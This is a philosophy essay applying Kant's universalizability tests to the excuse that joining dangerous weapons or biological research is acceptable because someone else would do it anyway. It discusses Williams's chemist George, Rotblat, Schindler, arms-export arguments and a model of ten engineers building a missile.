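# Kant's Contradiction in Conception and Contradiction in Will Tests Applied to Joining Dangerous Technology Projects

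## The excuse and Kant's two tests

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that morality rests on a principle of reason, and that a person can use this principle to test a reason for acting by supposing that everyone acted on it. The reason fails if nobody can coherently conceive of a world in which everyone acts on it, which philosophers call a contradiction in conception. It also fails if such a world is conceivable but no rational agent could will it, which they call a contradiction in will. Both tests apply to the excuse people give for joining work they believe is dangerous, that someone else would do it anyway if they stayed out.

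In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) has a fictional chemist offer this defence. The chemist's younger colleague George has just finished a doctorate and cannot find work. Poor health limits the jobs George could do, and his wife works to support the family, which has bad effects on their small children. The older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man is not too keen on it either, but he points out that George's refusal will not make the job or the laboratory disappear. He also knows that the job would then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. He adds in confidence that he is offering to help partly because this zeal alarms him.

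The older chemist concedes George's objection to the research but treats it as making no difference. His reasoning is the excuse, the claim that joining a dangerous project is acceptable because others would do the work anyway. (The word "excuse" need not imply that the reasoning is bad.) There are also other reasons for George to join, since his children need the money and he might do some good by keeping the zealous rival out. A person could care a great deal about one of these reasons and not at all about the other, which matters when stating the excuse precisely.

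Williams used the case to criticize utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. For a utilitarian, it makes no difference in itself whether George or the rival brings about an outcome, so if things are as the older man describes them, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this answer was wrong because it leaves out the idea that a person is specially responsible for his own acts and not for other people's, an idea he connected with George's integrity. Kant would examine the principle George would be acting on if he said yes, rather than the sum of outcomes or the commitments around which George has built his life.

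### Maxims and the Formula of Universal Law

Kant calls such a principle a maxim. In *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals* (1786, in Orr's open translation), which most English editions call the *Groundwork*, he defines a maxim as the "subjective principle of acting" (note at 4:420–421, the volume and pages in the Academy edition, the standard German edition of his works). A person does act on a maxim, whereas a practical law is the principle on which every rational being ought to act. Reason fits the maxim to the person's condition, which Kant says often includes ignorance or inclination. So a maxim can rest on a false belief. If George takes the post because he thinks the laboratory would carry on without him, that belief is part of his maxim whether or not it is true.

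The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* breaks a maxim into three parts: a type of act, the type of circumstance in which the person will do it, and the end the person hopes to achieve. People tend to leave out the end. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, insists that a maxim include the agent's reason, because in her view Kant's principle tests whether a reason for acting is sufficient, and one cannot test a reason that the maxim omits. George might take the post for the salary or to keep the rival out. He would be acting on a different maxim in each case, even though his actions would look the same to an onlooker.

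Kant reaches the principle by elimination. Most imperatives are hypothetical: they prescribe an action as the means to some purpose, and no longer apply to anyone who gives up that purpose. A moral imperative, if there is such a thing, has to be categorical, binding people whatever they want, so its content cannot come from any purpose. Kant argues that it can then require only that a person's maxim be fit to serve as a law for everyone. He therefore arrives at the Formula of Universal Law (4:421): "act only according to that maxim" by which one can at the same time will "that it become a universal law".

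Kant immediately restates the formula in terms of nature, saying that one should act as if one's maxim were to become, through one's will, a universal law of nature. This makes the principle usable because laws of nature have no exceptions, so one can imagine a "universalized world" in which everyone in the relevant circumstances acts on the maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts a four-step procedure from Onora O'Neill and John Rawls. A person states the maxim, turns it into a law of nature for all rational agents, asks whether the maxim is conceivable in a world with that law, and, if it is, asks whether he could rationally will to act on it there.

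Kant distinguishes the two tests at 4:424, just after working through an example of each kind of failure. Some maxims cannot even be thought of as universal laws of nature without contradiction. Others contain no such inner impossibility, but nobody can will them as universal laws, because a will that did so would contradict itself.

### The false promise

Kant describes a man who needs money and knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a set date. The man's maxim is to borrow money whenever he believes he needs it and promise to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant grants that this policy might suit the man's interests for his whole life, but asks whether it is right.

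If the maxim became a law, everyone who believes himself in need would promise whatever he likes, with no intention of keeping his word. Nobody would believe the promise, and people would laugh at it as "idle pretense". On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, the false promising happens by a law of nature, so one can assume that everybody knows about it, and no practice of taking people at their word could ever arise. But the borrower needs that practice because he means to take advantage of someone who trusts him, so he has to conceive of a world that both contains promises and contains none.

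This contradiction arises only when the borrower wills both that he borrow on a false promise and that everyone do the same. The maxim alone is consistent, since swindlers act on it. McCarty (2017) points out in *The Contradictions* that the expected result, a world where nobody lends to people in need, contains no contradiction either.

John Stuart Mill complained that Kant had never found a contradiction in the universal adoption of immoral rules, only consequences that no one would choose. Korsgaard replies that an appeal to bad consequences could not give Kant what he needs. One could define a rational being as one that opposes bad consequences, which would make it a contradiction for such a being to will them. But Kant is trying to show that reason leads to morality, and this definition would assume morality from the start. A world in which everyone helps to build dangerous technology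 may be terrible without being contradictory, so a critic who wants to condemn the excuse on Kant's terms has to show more than a bad outcome.

Kant writes that universal false promising would make impossible both the promise and "perhaps the end" that the borrower hoped to achieve by it. Scholars disagree about where the contradiction lies. On the logical reading, universalizing the maxim makes the action itself impossible, while on the practical reading it defeats the purpose stated in the maxim. Korsgaard set out both readings, along with a third that appeals to purposes in nature. The dispute was still continuing in 2019, when *Defending the Traditional Interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature* answered a newer group of critics.

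### The refusal to help

The man in Kant's other example is doing well and does not actively wrong anyone. He sees people struggling whom he could easily help and thinks, "what's that to me?" He will not take anything from them or even envy them, but he does not feel like contributing to their welfare.

Kant finds nothing incoherent in a world where everyone lives like this, so the maxim passes the contradiction in conception test. The human race could survive in such a world, and might even do better than it does now, when people talk about compassion but also cheat each other. The maxim fails the contradiction in will test because the man who wills this world has to live in it too. He may sometimes need other people's love and compassion, and the law he willed would leave him no hope of receiving either.

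The most natural explanation of why this is a contradiction, and not merely imprudent, draws on two earlier claims in the *Groundwork*. All human beings, by natural necessity, have their own happiness as an end (4:415), and a person who wills an end also wills, so far as reason governs him, the indispensable means to it that are in his power (4:417). Human beings fall ill and run out of money, and cannot count on happiness without anyone's help. A rational person is therefore already committed to help being available, and cannot consistently will a world without it. The argument is harder to apply to someone who sincerely says he would rather be ruined than accept help. It seems to apply to him only if the need for help comes with being a finite creature, so that he cannot get rid of it by changing what he wants.

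### Narrow and wide duties

Kant ties a different kind of duty to each test. A maxim that nobody can think as a universal law conflicts with strict or narrower duty, which he describes as "never slackening", while a maxim that nobody can will as a universal law conflicts with wide duty, which people earn merit by fulfilling. Narrow duties forbid or require definite acts, so the borrower must never make the false promise. Wide duties require a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of other people, but leave room to choose how to serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Thomas Hill, describes a wide duty as a requirement to do something "sometimes and to some extent".

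The latitude is smaller than it sounds. In his later work *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant writes that in these cases the law can command only the maxim, so it cannot fix how a person should act for the end or how much he should do. But he allows no exceptions to the maxim itself. A person may only limit one duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits the general love of one's neighbour. Someone who occasionally falls short of a wide duty shows a lack of moral strength but is not necessarily guilty, unless he has made it a principle not to comply, as the man who asks what other people's troubles are to him has done.

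If the excuse fails one of the tests, the kind of duty George has depends on which one. A failure in conception would flatly prohibit acting from that maxim. A failure in will would also rule the maxim out, but the duty behind it would be a duty to take up some end, and George could work out how to serve that end alongside what he owes his children. The match between tests and duties is rougher than the passage at 4:424 suggests. Kant warns in a footnote that he is reserving his proper division of duties for a future book. Korsgaard notes that in that book he placed the duty not to commit suicide, which he regards as perfect, among the duties of virtue, which he generally calls wide.

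### An imagined world, not a forecast

George might protest that he is one man considering one job, and that accepting it will not turn every chemist into a weapons researcher. Kant would agree. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:69), he tells the agent to ask whether he could will his action if it happened by a law of nature in a system he himself belonged to. Kant observes that a man who secretly allows himself to deceive knows very well that "it does not follow that everyone else does so". A man who lacks compassion when nobody is looking does not make other people callous either.

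Kant calls the imagined law of nature a "type" of the moral law, or roughly a stand-in for it. Nobody can perceive or picture the moral law, because it concerns how a free will ought to determine itself, not how events unfold. But everyone has the idea of a law of nature and uses it constantly in ordinary judgement. It shares the bare form of lawfulness with the moral law, so a person can borrow that form to judge a maxim. Kant allows only the form to be borrowed, and he warns especially against sliding into what he calls empiricism, which makes good and evil depend on the consequences that people experience.

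So the universalized world is unrelated to the worry that George might set a bad example. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridgement of the same essay, Williams dismisses that worry because George's position is not public enough for it to arise, and because other people have probably already settled their attitude to such work. A utilitarian has to estimate George's influence on others, since it is one of the consequences of his choice. Kant's tests give the same result for George's maxim even if nobody ever hears what he decided.

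The two tests are meant to expose a kind of favouritism. Kant writes at 4:424 that when people transgress a duty, they do not actually will that their maxim become a universal law. They want the opposite to remain the law in general, but make an exception for themselves, or only for this one time. The secret deceiver, for example, wants everyone else to go on being honest, because otherwise nobody would trust him.

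The excuse fits this pattern much less neatly. The older man argues that a rival is ready to step in, so George would only be doing what somebody else was about to do. If George is making an exception of himself, he is not relying on other chemists to stay away from the laboratory, and any contradiction must be harder to find than the borrower's. Which of the two tests, if any, does the excuse fail, and what follows for the work itself?

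## Three maxims behind "someone else would do it anyway"

Neither test can be applied yet, because "someone else would do it anyway" is not yet a maxim. It describes a circumstance, that the project will go ahead regardless, but leaves out why the speaker wants to join. Both a person who wants the salary and a person who hopes to make the project safer could say it.

Korsgaard finds the same gap in an example by Paul Dietrichson, a defender of the logical reading. Dietrichson imagines a woman whose maxim is to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this maxim is badly formed, because a baby's weight is not by itself recognizable as a reason for killing it. She substitutes a maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. This maxim is no less monstrous, but it includes a purpose, and so a reason that Kant's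 formula can test.

An engineer has no reason to work on a missile just because other people will finish it without her. Other people will finish thousands of things without her, and she feels no need to help with those. At most, their readiness to do the work counters a reason she had for staying away. She still needs a purpose for joining, and three seem most likely.

### The three maxims

Suppose the engineer has two job offers, one from a firm that makes medical scanners and a better one from a firm that designs guidance systems for missiles. She thinks the missiles will make a war more likely, but that the firm will deliver them on time whatever she does, so she takes the better offer. She is acting on the indifferent maxim: "To gain pay and standing, I will join a dangerous project whenever it would go ahead without me." She may care a good deal about war, but the maxim is indifferent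 because its purpose doesn't depend on how the project turns out. She would earn the same salary if the missiles were never used.

A virologist might join for a different reason. He believes a laboratory is wrong to make influenza strains more transmissible, but it is hiring a new head of biosafety, and the other finalist has a record of approving experiments with little scrutiny. He takes the post on the mitigating maxim: "To make the outcome less bad, I will join whenever my place would otherwise go to someone less careful." George the chemist could accept his job on this maxim or on the engineer's.

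Oskar Schindler is a hard case for anyone who thinks that such a purpose can never justify joining. MacAskill (2013) points out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and deliberately ran them less efficiently than his replacement would have. He was also earning money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. MacAskill is mainly interested in people who take a harmful but lucrative job to give the money away, and that purpose would need its own maxim. The mitigating maxim covers only the good that people do by holding a post in place of somebody worse.

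The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the wartime project to build the atomic bomb because he feared that Hitler would get one. His reason comes close to the racing maxim: "To have the technology before less careful rivals, I will build it whenever they would build it." In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he recalled being very unhappy about the work but carrying on because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, decided that his presence was "no longer justified", and resigned.

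### Two meanings of "anyway"

People who say the work would happen anyway can mean one of two things. In the replacement form of the excuse, someone else would take the post they refuse, as George's older colleague predicted. In the overdetermination form, the people already taking part would complete the project even if the post stayed empty.

The indifferent maxim covers both forms, since either way the project goes ahead without the engineer. The mitigating maxim requires replacement, because the virologist must be taking the place of someone careless. The racing maxim fits neither form exactly. A rival who is building the technology does not give up his project when someone else starts another, so there may be two dangerous projects instead of one.

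The claim that someone else would do the job is also a prediction, and people make it too easily. 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on how to do good with their careers, partly retracted its earlier view of replacement in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Early on, it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero because somebody else would have done the work, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It now called that view misleadingly simple. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is usually the strongest candidate and so will do the job better than the runner-up, who goes to work somewhere else. And even if replacement cancels half the harm of a very harmful job, the remaining harm is still large.

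The mitigating maxim has a problem if the laboratory picks the virologist because he is the best scientist available, since its dangerous experiments may then go faster with him there. To make the outcome less bad, he has to be more cautious than the runner-up or, like Schindler, do parts of the job badly on purpose. The careless runner-up may also find a post at another laboratory, where nobody restrains him.

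Opponents of abolishing the British slave trade made the same prediction about countries, arguing that if Britain stopped, other nations would increase their trade. William Pitt, the prime minister, replied that they would not, because the French were busy putting down a rebellion in Saint-Domingue and other countries lacked the capital. But he did not want to rest his case on this, so he also asked how such an evil could ever end if every nation waited for the whole world to agree.

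### When the replacement would be worse

Suppose the prediction is right, and the replacement would do more damage. Moral philosophers call this situation "the moral problem of worse actors". Someone is considering an act that, other things being equal, she ought not to do. If she does not do it, a worse person intends to, and the consequences would be much worse. She can foresee all this easily and reliably, and only one of them can do it at a time.

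In a simple case, Captain Responsible receives an order to raid a distant village. He believes the order is a mistake, since the village poses no grave threat and civilians will probably die. If he refuses, Captain Reckless will lead the raid. Responsible calculates that a handful of people will die if he leads it and hundreds if Reckless does.

Talisman Oil faced a real case of this problem. Around 2000 it was a minority partner in an oil consortium in Sudan whose revenues helped the government fight a civil war. Under heavy pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to India's Oil and Natural Gas Company, which was less susceptible to such pressure and less likely to insist on good practice in security, labour or the environment. The Canadian government, which had regularly pressed Sudan over human rights, also lost influence. This case is less clear than the captain's,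 which stipulates the number of deaths. Sudan's government received oil revenue whoever owned the stake, so the claim that Talisman's exit made matters worse depends on how much good its presence had been doing.

Under this definition, the problem arises only when a person can block somebody else's harmful act by doing the same thing herself. The definition excludes cases where the replacement would do the same harm, or only slightly more or less. It also excludes harms that accumulate, as when each additional arms dealer in a war zone puts more weapons into people's hands, and harms that are heavily overdetermined. If hundreds of companies are considering dumping toxic waste in a river and one load is enough to spoil it, no company prevents anything by dumping first.

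So the virologist can appeal to the problem of worse actors, but the missile engineer cannot if her replacement would be much like her. Someone acting on the racing maxim can appeal to it only if finishing first would stop the rivals from building, or at least using, the technology. That is a much stronger claim than saying that the rivals are building it too.

On the standard account, when a person really faces a worse actor, the act becomes permissible as the gap between the consequences of acting and refusing grows. It may become obligatory if the gap is large enough, though some acts are so bad that morality can never require a decent person to do them. The account rejects two simpler views. If other people's foreseeable acts never mattered, George should refuse the laboratory job even if his refusal led to a weapon that killed hundreds of millions. If only the outcome mattered, a commander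 would be obliged to lead a massacre of a thousand innocent people if his deputy would otherwise kill the same thousand and also break somebody's finger.

Even when the act is permissible, it remains objectionable because the reasons against it still apply. These reasons give the person further duties to say openly that the act is bad, do it as harmlessly as she can, support rules that would stop everyone from doing it, and help compensate the victims. George, for example, might have to give part of his salary to organizations that work with survivors of war.

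This account weighs reasons against outcomes, which neither of Kant's tests does, so it cannot show that the mitigating maxim passes them. But like those tests, it depends on a person's purpose, and it distinguishes acting to stop a worse actor from acting merely because a worse actor is there. George might sincerely intend to keep the zealot out, or he might just be glad to have the zealot as an excuse.

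### When the replacement would be no worse

If the replacement would do about the same harm, the excuse becomes what the political theorist Christensen calls the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. Politicians use it to defend selling weapons to oppressive and aggressive governments, arguing that the sale leaves the victims no worse off because another country would have supplied the weapons. In 2014, the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas against pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then the British foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought the gas from the United States.

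Christensen doubts that exporters usually know enough to say that someone else would make the sale anyway. They would have to know what other suppliers are offering, in what quantity, when and at what price. If Britain sells more cheaply than the Americans would, the buyer has money left over for more weapons. Britain also issues some export licences with no limit on quantity, including one for Hong Kong in 2015. A government that does not know how many weapons it has allowed firms to sell can hardly claim to know that the sales make no difference.

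His main reply grants that the victims would have faced the same weapons anyway, but holds that a sale can still inflict what he calls an expressed harm, the insult people suffer when they reasonably take a seller to be giving their interests little weight. If Britain sells the gas, the United States does not sell that same consignment, so one country's material harm replaces the other's. Insults add up instead, because several countries can offer weapons to the same regime at once and invite its officials to their arms fairs, and each of these acts further insults the people whom the regime abuses. A country that sells and offers weapons can therefore make these people worse off than they would have been, even though it adds nothing to the regime's arsenal.

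The reply succeeds against a politician who says that a sale makes no difference, but it is fairly weak. Christensen accepts that one would have to weigh an expressed harm against any good the sale does. The harm also occurs only if the victims find out about the sale. He considers whether governments could avoid it by trading in secret, and answers that there are independent reasons to want the arms trade in the open, such as rooting out corruption. That answer is reasonable for governments, but it helps less with individuals, because people who live within range of the missiles will never hear that one more engineer accepted a job.

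A distinction he draws along the way is more useful for the engineer. A conditional exporter sells weapons only if she expects the sale to make no difference, while an unconditional exporter sells them either way. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* explains for general readers that a sale may well be unlikely to make a difference, but whether this influenced the decision to sell is a separate question. Both exporters can truthfully say that the regime would have bought its weapons elsewhere, but only the conditional exporter's decision depended on it.

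### What "because others would" adds to each maxim

The same question applies to the engineer. Would she turn down the job if her refusal would stop the missiles? If so, the readiness of others is a condition of her acting, and the indifferent maxim describes her correctly. If she would take the job anyway, her real maxim is "To gain pay and standing, I will join a dangerous project", and she mentions the readiness of others only to answer objections. Her later conduct may help show which maxim she holds. If she accepts repeated promotions with ever larger bonuses, then moves to an even worse weapons maker, her participation probably never depended on whether others would do the work.

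Rotblat did have it, since he left once he believed the Germans had stopped. The purpose of the racing maxim also includes the rivals, because nobody can want to be ahead without someone to be ahead of. McCarty has argued that such comparisons belong in a maxim's purpose rather than its description of the act, because a runner controls how hard she runs but not whether she wins. The racing maxim fits this view, since the builder's act is to build the technology and his purpose is to have it first.

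The virologist's method depends on what others would do. He makes the outcome less bad by keeping the careless candidate out, so if the other finalist were just as careful, his joining would improve nothing.

These differences affect what belongs in the maxim, and the wording can decide whether it passes the tests. If people could add any condition about others' behaviour, almost any maxim would pass. To prevent this, Wieland (2024), in *Kantian Free Riding*, considers a rule that a maxim should mention other people's conduct when this shows how the agent pursues his purpose, but not when it serves only to avoid a contradiction. A tennis player who wants to avoid waiting can say that she plays when others do not, because that is how she gets an empty court. A man who wants to avoid work by taking a slave cannot add "when others do not take me as a slave", because this condition saves his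 maxim from contradiction but has nothing to do with how he avoids work.

By this rule the virologist may mention the careless candidate, and a racing builder may mention his rivals. The engineer would have to drop her condition even if she is sincere, because she does not earn her salary by means of the project going ahead without her. Wieland also discusses a different rule, under which a maxim includes any detail that would change what the agent does if it were different. That rule would let a sincere engineer keep her condition, because she would refuse the job if her refusal mattered. But it would also let the slaveholder keep his, because he presumably would not take a slave if doing so led to his own enslavement. Neither rule settles how to word the engineer's maxim. The indifferent maxim keeps the condition, which assumes she is sincere. The shorter version omits the condition and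 may get a different result under the tests.

Wieland finds the first rule insufficient as well, because it lets through an unfair maxim. A thousand fishers agree to clean up a polluted lake on which they all depend. One of them decides to skip his share, but only when enough others do theirs. He relies on their work to get both a healthy lake and a free weekend, so the rule lets him include that condition in his maxim. Wieland argues that the lake would still get clean if everyone adopted this maxim, so it passes, even though the man is plainly free riding. The virologist and the racing builder do not exploit other people's good behaviour in this way, but the case matters for them too, because it shows that a condition can be an honest part of someone's method without making the maxim acceptable.

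Wieland's preferred solution is for people to make their conduct depend on what others want, not merely on what others do. The fisher would have to ask whether the others would also rather stay at home. This may be a problem for the racing maxim, which mentions only what the rivals would do. The rivals may be building the technology because they expect somebody else to, and may wish that nobody would. A person acting on the racing maxim would build it even then.

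## Is a world where everyone joins logically possible?

On the logical reading, a maxim fails if universalizing it makes the action itself impossible. This reading suits the false promise because people can make promises only within a practice. Korsgaard explains this with John Rawls's idea of a practice as a set of rules that exists only while people generally acknowledge and follow them. A practice can survive some violations, as promising does, but once everyone breaks its rules, it no longer serves its purpose and people abandon it for something else. Lenders who can't trust a promise of repayment either stop lending or find another way to protect their money, so the borrower can no longer make the promise he planned.

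Hegel objected to a similar example of Kant's, in which a man considers keeping money that someone has deposited with him. Hegel argued that a world without deposits contains no contradiction, so Kant must have assumed that there ought to be deposits. Korsgaard replies, as she does for the false promise, that the man would be using deposits in a world that has none. To show that the excuse fails in the same way, a critic has to find something that joining requires and that universal joining would remove.

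Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, doubts that even universal false promising would end promising. A sensible liar breaks his word only when it suits him, so people would still keep many promises. If a fifth of promises were false and nobody could tell which, it would still be reasonable to believe them. Some people would never learn how unreliable promises had become, and a lender who trusted nobody could still lend if a court would recover the money. The point about sensible liars changes Kant's example, in which everyone covered by the maxim knows he will never repay and lies about it. The lender who relies on a court is not trusting the borrower's word, so the liar has lost the trust he meant to exploit. But Sesardić is right that Kant's argument needs a claim about how people would react to universal lying, which does not follow from logic alone.

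Joining a dangerous project, by contrast, would still be possible if everyone did it. If everyone who could work on a missile did so, the project would still exist, with more staff. Universal lying destroys the trust that the liar needs, but each further person who joins usually makes the engineer's excuse, that the missiles would be finished without her, more likely to be true.

### Ten engineers and a missile

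Suppose only ten engineers can build a certain missile, and any three of them are enough. Each follows the rule "join if and only if the others taking part are enough". This rule is the overdetermination form of the indifferent maxim, as a sincere person would hold it.

Let *k* be the number who join. A joiner finds *k* − 1 others taking part, while someone who stays out finds *k*. Everyone follows the rule if each joiner finds at least three others and each person who stays out finds fewer than three.

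| Engineers who join | Others a joiner finds | Others an outsider finds | Is everyone following the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No, the joiner should have stayed out |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | No, both joiners should have stayed out |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | No, the joiners should have stayed out and the others should have joined |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | No, the six outsiders should have joined |
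| 5 | 4 | 5 | No, the five outsiders should have joined |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | No, the four outsiders should have joined |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | No, the three outsiders should have joined |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | No, the two outsiders should have joined |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | No, the one outsider should have joined |
| 10 | 9 | – | Yes |

Only *k* = 0 and *k* = 10 are consistent. A joiner follows the rule only if *k* is at least four, and an outsider only if *k* is at most two, so a mixed group would have to meet both conditions at once, which is impossible.

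The rule is consistent with all ten engineers working on the project, each correctly believing that the other nine are more than enough. It is also consistent with all ten staying home, each correctly believing that the project would not go ahead without her. The rule therefore can't explain why anyone joined. If the engineers decide one at a time and nobody has joined yet, the first stays out because she has no colleagues, and so does everyone after her.

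Somebody has to join for another reason. If three enthusiasts join because they love missiles, each of the other seven finds at least three people taking part, so all seven join, and no other outcome is consistent. With only two enthusiasts, the other eight could either all join or all stay out.

If the missile instead needs all ten engineers, each joiner has at most nine others, so nobody can truthfully say that the others are enough. Everyone joining on this rule would be inconsistent, and the only consistent outcome is that nobody joins. If the missile needs nine engineers, everyone can join, because each joiner has exactly nine others. Universal joining is therefore possible only when there is at least one engineer to spare.

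Even when the missile needs all ten engineers, the engineer's excuse fails differently from the borrower's false promise. A false promise works until everyone makes one, whereas her excuse was false from the start, because nine people were never going to be enough. Her maxim also doesn't require anyone to do something impossible. The British philosopher F. H. Bradley objected that "succour the poor" would contradict itself on Kant's test, since no poor would be left if everyone obeyed it. Korsgaard replies that the maxim is to help those who need it, and people can still hold that maxim when nobody needs help. It "merely gives one nothing to do". Ten engineers can likewise all hold the maxim of joining if the other nine are enough, even though the other nine never are. One who joins anyway either has miscounted or is acting on some other maxim.

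### One post and many candidates

To test the replacement form of the excuse, suppose the influenza laboratory has one vacancy and ten qualified candidates who would all accept it. Whoever gets the job can truthfully say that somebody else would have taken it. This remains true when the maxim is universalized, because even more people would then be willing to take the job.

The ten candidates cannot all hold one post, but that does not make the maxim contradictory. Ted McNair argued similarly that a maxim of killing people whenever this is necessary to get what one wants is contradictory, because two people might both need to kill the same third person and could not both do it. Kleingeld (2018) replies in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind* that once one of them has done it, the other no longer needs to. In the same way, once the laboratory has filled its post, the other nine have no offer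 to accept, so the maxim does not apply to them.

Suppose all ten candidates are sincere and would refuse a post that would otherwise stay empty. The laboratory approaches them one at a time, never returns to anyone who has refused, and tells everyone the order. The tenth candidate has nobody behind her, so she refuses. The ninth can work this out, so he knows nobody would replace him and refuses too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier candidate, and the post stays empty, even though each of them might have begun by citing the other nine as replacements. The excuse that someone else would take the job holds only if somebody in the queue would take it regardless, or if the candidates don't know where the queue ends. A world with an empty post is still coherent, however, so the maxim passes.

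The excuse is harder to defend if there are enough posts for everybody. Universal joining then removes something the excuse depends on, because once every qualified person has joined, nobody is left to replace anyone. If one of them leaves, either her post stays empty or a colleague moves into it and leaves his own empty.

*The Contradictions* gives the example of a maxim of owning slaves, which cannot be universal because every slave would then have to own slaves. Slave owners need people who are not owners, just as a person with a replacement needs someone who has not yet joined. But the slave owner's maxim contains no condition that could stop it from applying, so its universalized world is impossible. By contrast, a maxim of joining whenever a replacement is ready stops applying when replacements run out. People already on the project can't then use replacement to justify staying, though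 they may be able to appeal to overdetermination. If the project needs three people and has ten, one can leave without being replaced and the project will still go ahead.

### Is the excuse circular?

A critic might accept all these numbers and still find something wrong with the world where all ten engineers join. Each engineer joined because the other nine were enough. Their reasons therefore seem to depend on one another, with nothing else to support them.

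This is a fair description, but it is not a contradiction, because the ten engineers' statements can all be true. Each engineer claims that nine others are taking part and that three would be enough. These claims are about what the others are doing, not whether they are justified in doing it. Similarly, drivers in France can all keep to the right because other drivers do, without any contradiction.

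Also, only part of the engineer's justification is circular. She joins for pay and standing. She mentions the others only to explain why the danger of the work should not stop her, and this explanation is the circular part.

The critic has a point there. French drivers can justify their habit, since everyone is safer if they all keep to the same side. Asked why the missile should exist, the ten engineers can only reply that it was going to exist anyway. Each reply is true, but together the ten replies give no reason for building it, and the engineers would have followed their rule just as faithfully if they had all stayed at home. Someone who believes that a justification must end somewhere can reject the excuse on this ground. But that is a demand for a better reason, and on the logical reading, the test is only whether the universalized world is possible.

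The critic could instead press the point about time, since the first person to join an empty project cannot say that the others are enough. According to *Defending the Traditional Interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature*, in a related dispute about promising, James Furner objects that Korsgaard has the practice die out gradually, whereas Kant wrote that the maxim would destroy itself as soon as it became a law. The paper answers that the argument does not need the gradual decline, because we can suppose instead that everyone knows about the law. The ten engineers can already be at work in a universalized world if that world needs no history. If it does need one, an empty laboratory stays empty until somebody joins for another reason, but this is no contradiction, because a world where nobody joins also obeys the rule. Furner holds that a maxim fails only if a contradiction arises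 in every system of nature to which its law could belong, so on his view a single consistent world is enough for the excuse to pass.

### Promising, killing and building

Passing the logical reading is weak evidence in a maxim's favour, because some terrible maxims pass it too. Dietrichson pointed out that one can easily conceive of every mother acting on his example maxim of killing underweight babies, and the same is true of Korsgaard's corrected version. Dietrichson relied on the contradiction in will test to catch such maxims. Korsgaard thinks this misclassifies them, because failing that test leads to duties of virtue, which nobody may enforce. But killing a child is an injustice, and the law may rightly prevent it by force.

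She traces the problem to a difference between conventional and natural actions. Conventional actions, such as promising, depend on a practice, while natural actions, such as killing, depend only on the laws of nature, so no amount of killing will make killing impossible. Barbara Herman reached the same result with a maxim of killing whenever it is necessary to get what one wants. According to Kleingeld, Herman thought a world governed by this maxim would be violent and less populous but entirely conceivable, and noted that Hobbes had described such a world.

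Other philosophers have tried to produce a contradiction by adding a premise. Sven Nyholm adds the premise that people ought to preserve the humanity in each person. Andrews Reath redescribes the killing as an attempt to eliminate someone's agency, which he thinks conflicts with the killer's assumption of his own autonomy. Kleingeld objects that neither premise appears in the maxim or in the Formula of Universal Law. Adding them may show that Kant's ethics as a whole condemns the killing, but not that the formula does so on its own. The same objection would apply to a critic of the excuse who added a premise about the value of the lives that a missile threatens.

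Building a technology is, in most cases, a natural action. Making a nerve agent depends on chemistry, which works the same however many people use it. If everyone who could make the agent did so, there would be more of it. They might all die as a result, but such a world would still be logically possible.

Some technologies are exceptions because using them abuses a practice they depend on. A machine that prints perfect counterfeit banknotes is useful only while people accept banknotes. If everyone who could build and use one did so, people would soon stop accepting banknotes, and the machine would be useless.

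Joining is different from building, because it requires employers, contracts and wages. Another of Korsgaard's examples is someone who kills a rival to get his job. *The Contradictions* objects that although killing is a natural action, bringing in employment makes the example a conventional one. By the same reasoning, joining a missile project for pay is a conventional action even though building the missile is a natural one.

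This does not help the critic much. The false promise produces a contradiction because it depends on a practice whose rules it breaks. The engineer follows the rules of employment, since she does the agreed work and collects her wages. If everyone behaved as she does, employment would continue.

Someone who joins in order to do the job badly has more trouble passing the test. Suppose he acts on the mitigating maxim, as Schindler might have done, but gets his post by promising work that he secretly means to spoil. If everyone opposed to a project did this, and everyone knew it, employers could not trust such a recruit's promise, and he would not get the post he needs to do any good. On the logical reading, the saboteur may therefore fail the test while the engineer who only wants the salary passes, which is an uncomfortable result for defenders of that reading. The virologist avoids this problem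 if he is open with the laboratory about the stricter precautions he intends to impose.

### Revised logical readings

The logical reading still has defenders despite its trouble with killing. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that it is more faithful to Kant's text than Korsgaard's practical reading. *Maxims and Practical Contradictions* also finds that the logical reading fits the text better, and urges sympathetic interpreters to focus on improving it. Neither defence affects the verdict on the excuse, because neither changes what must be impossible before a maxim fails the test, though several revisions of the reading do change this.

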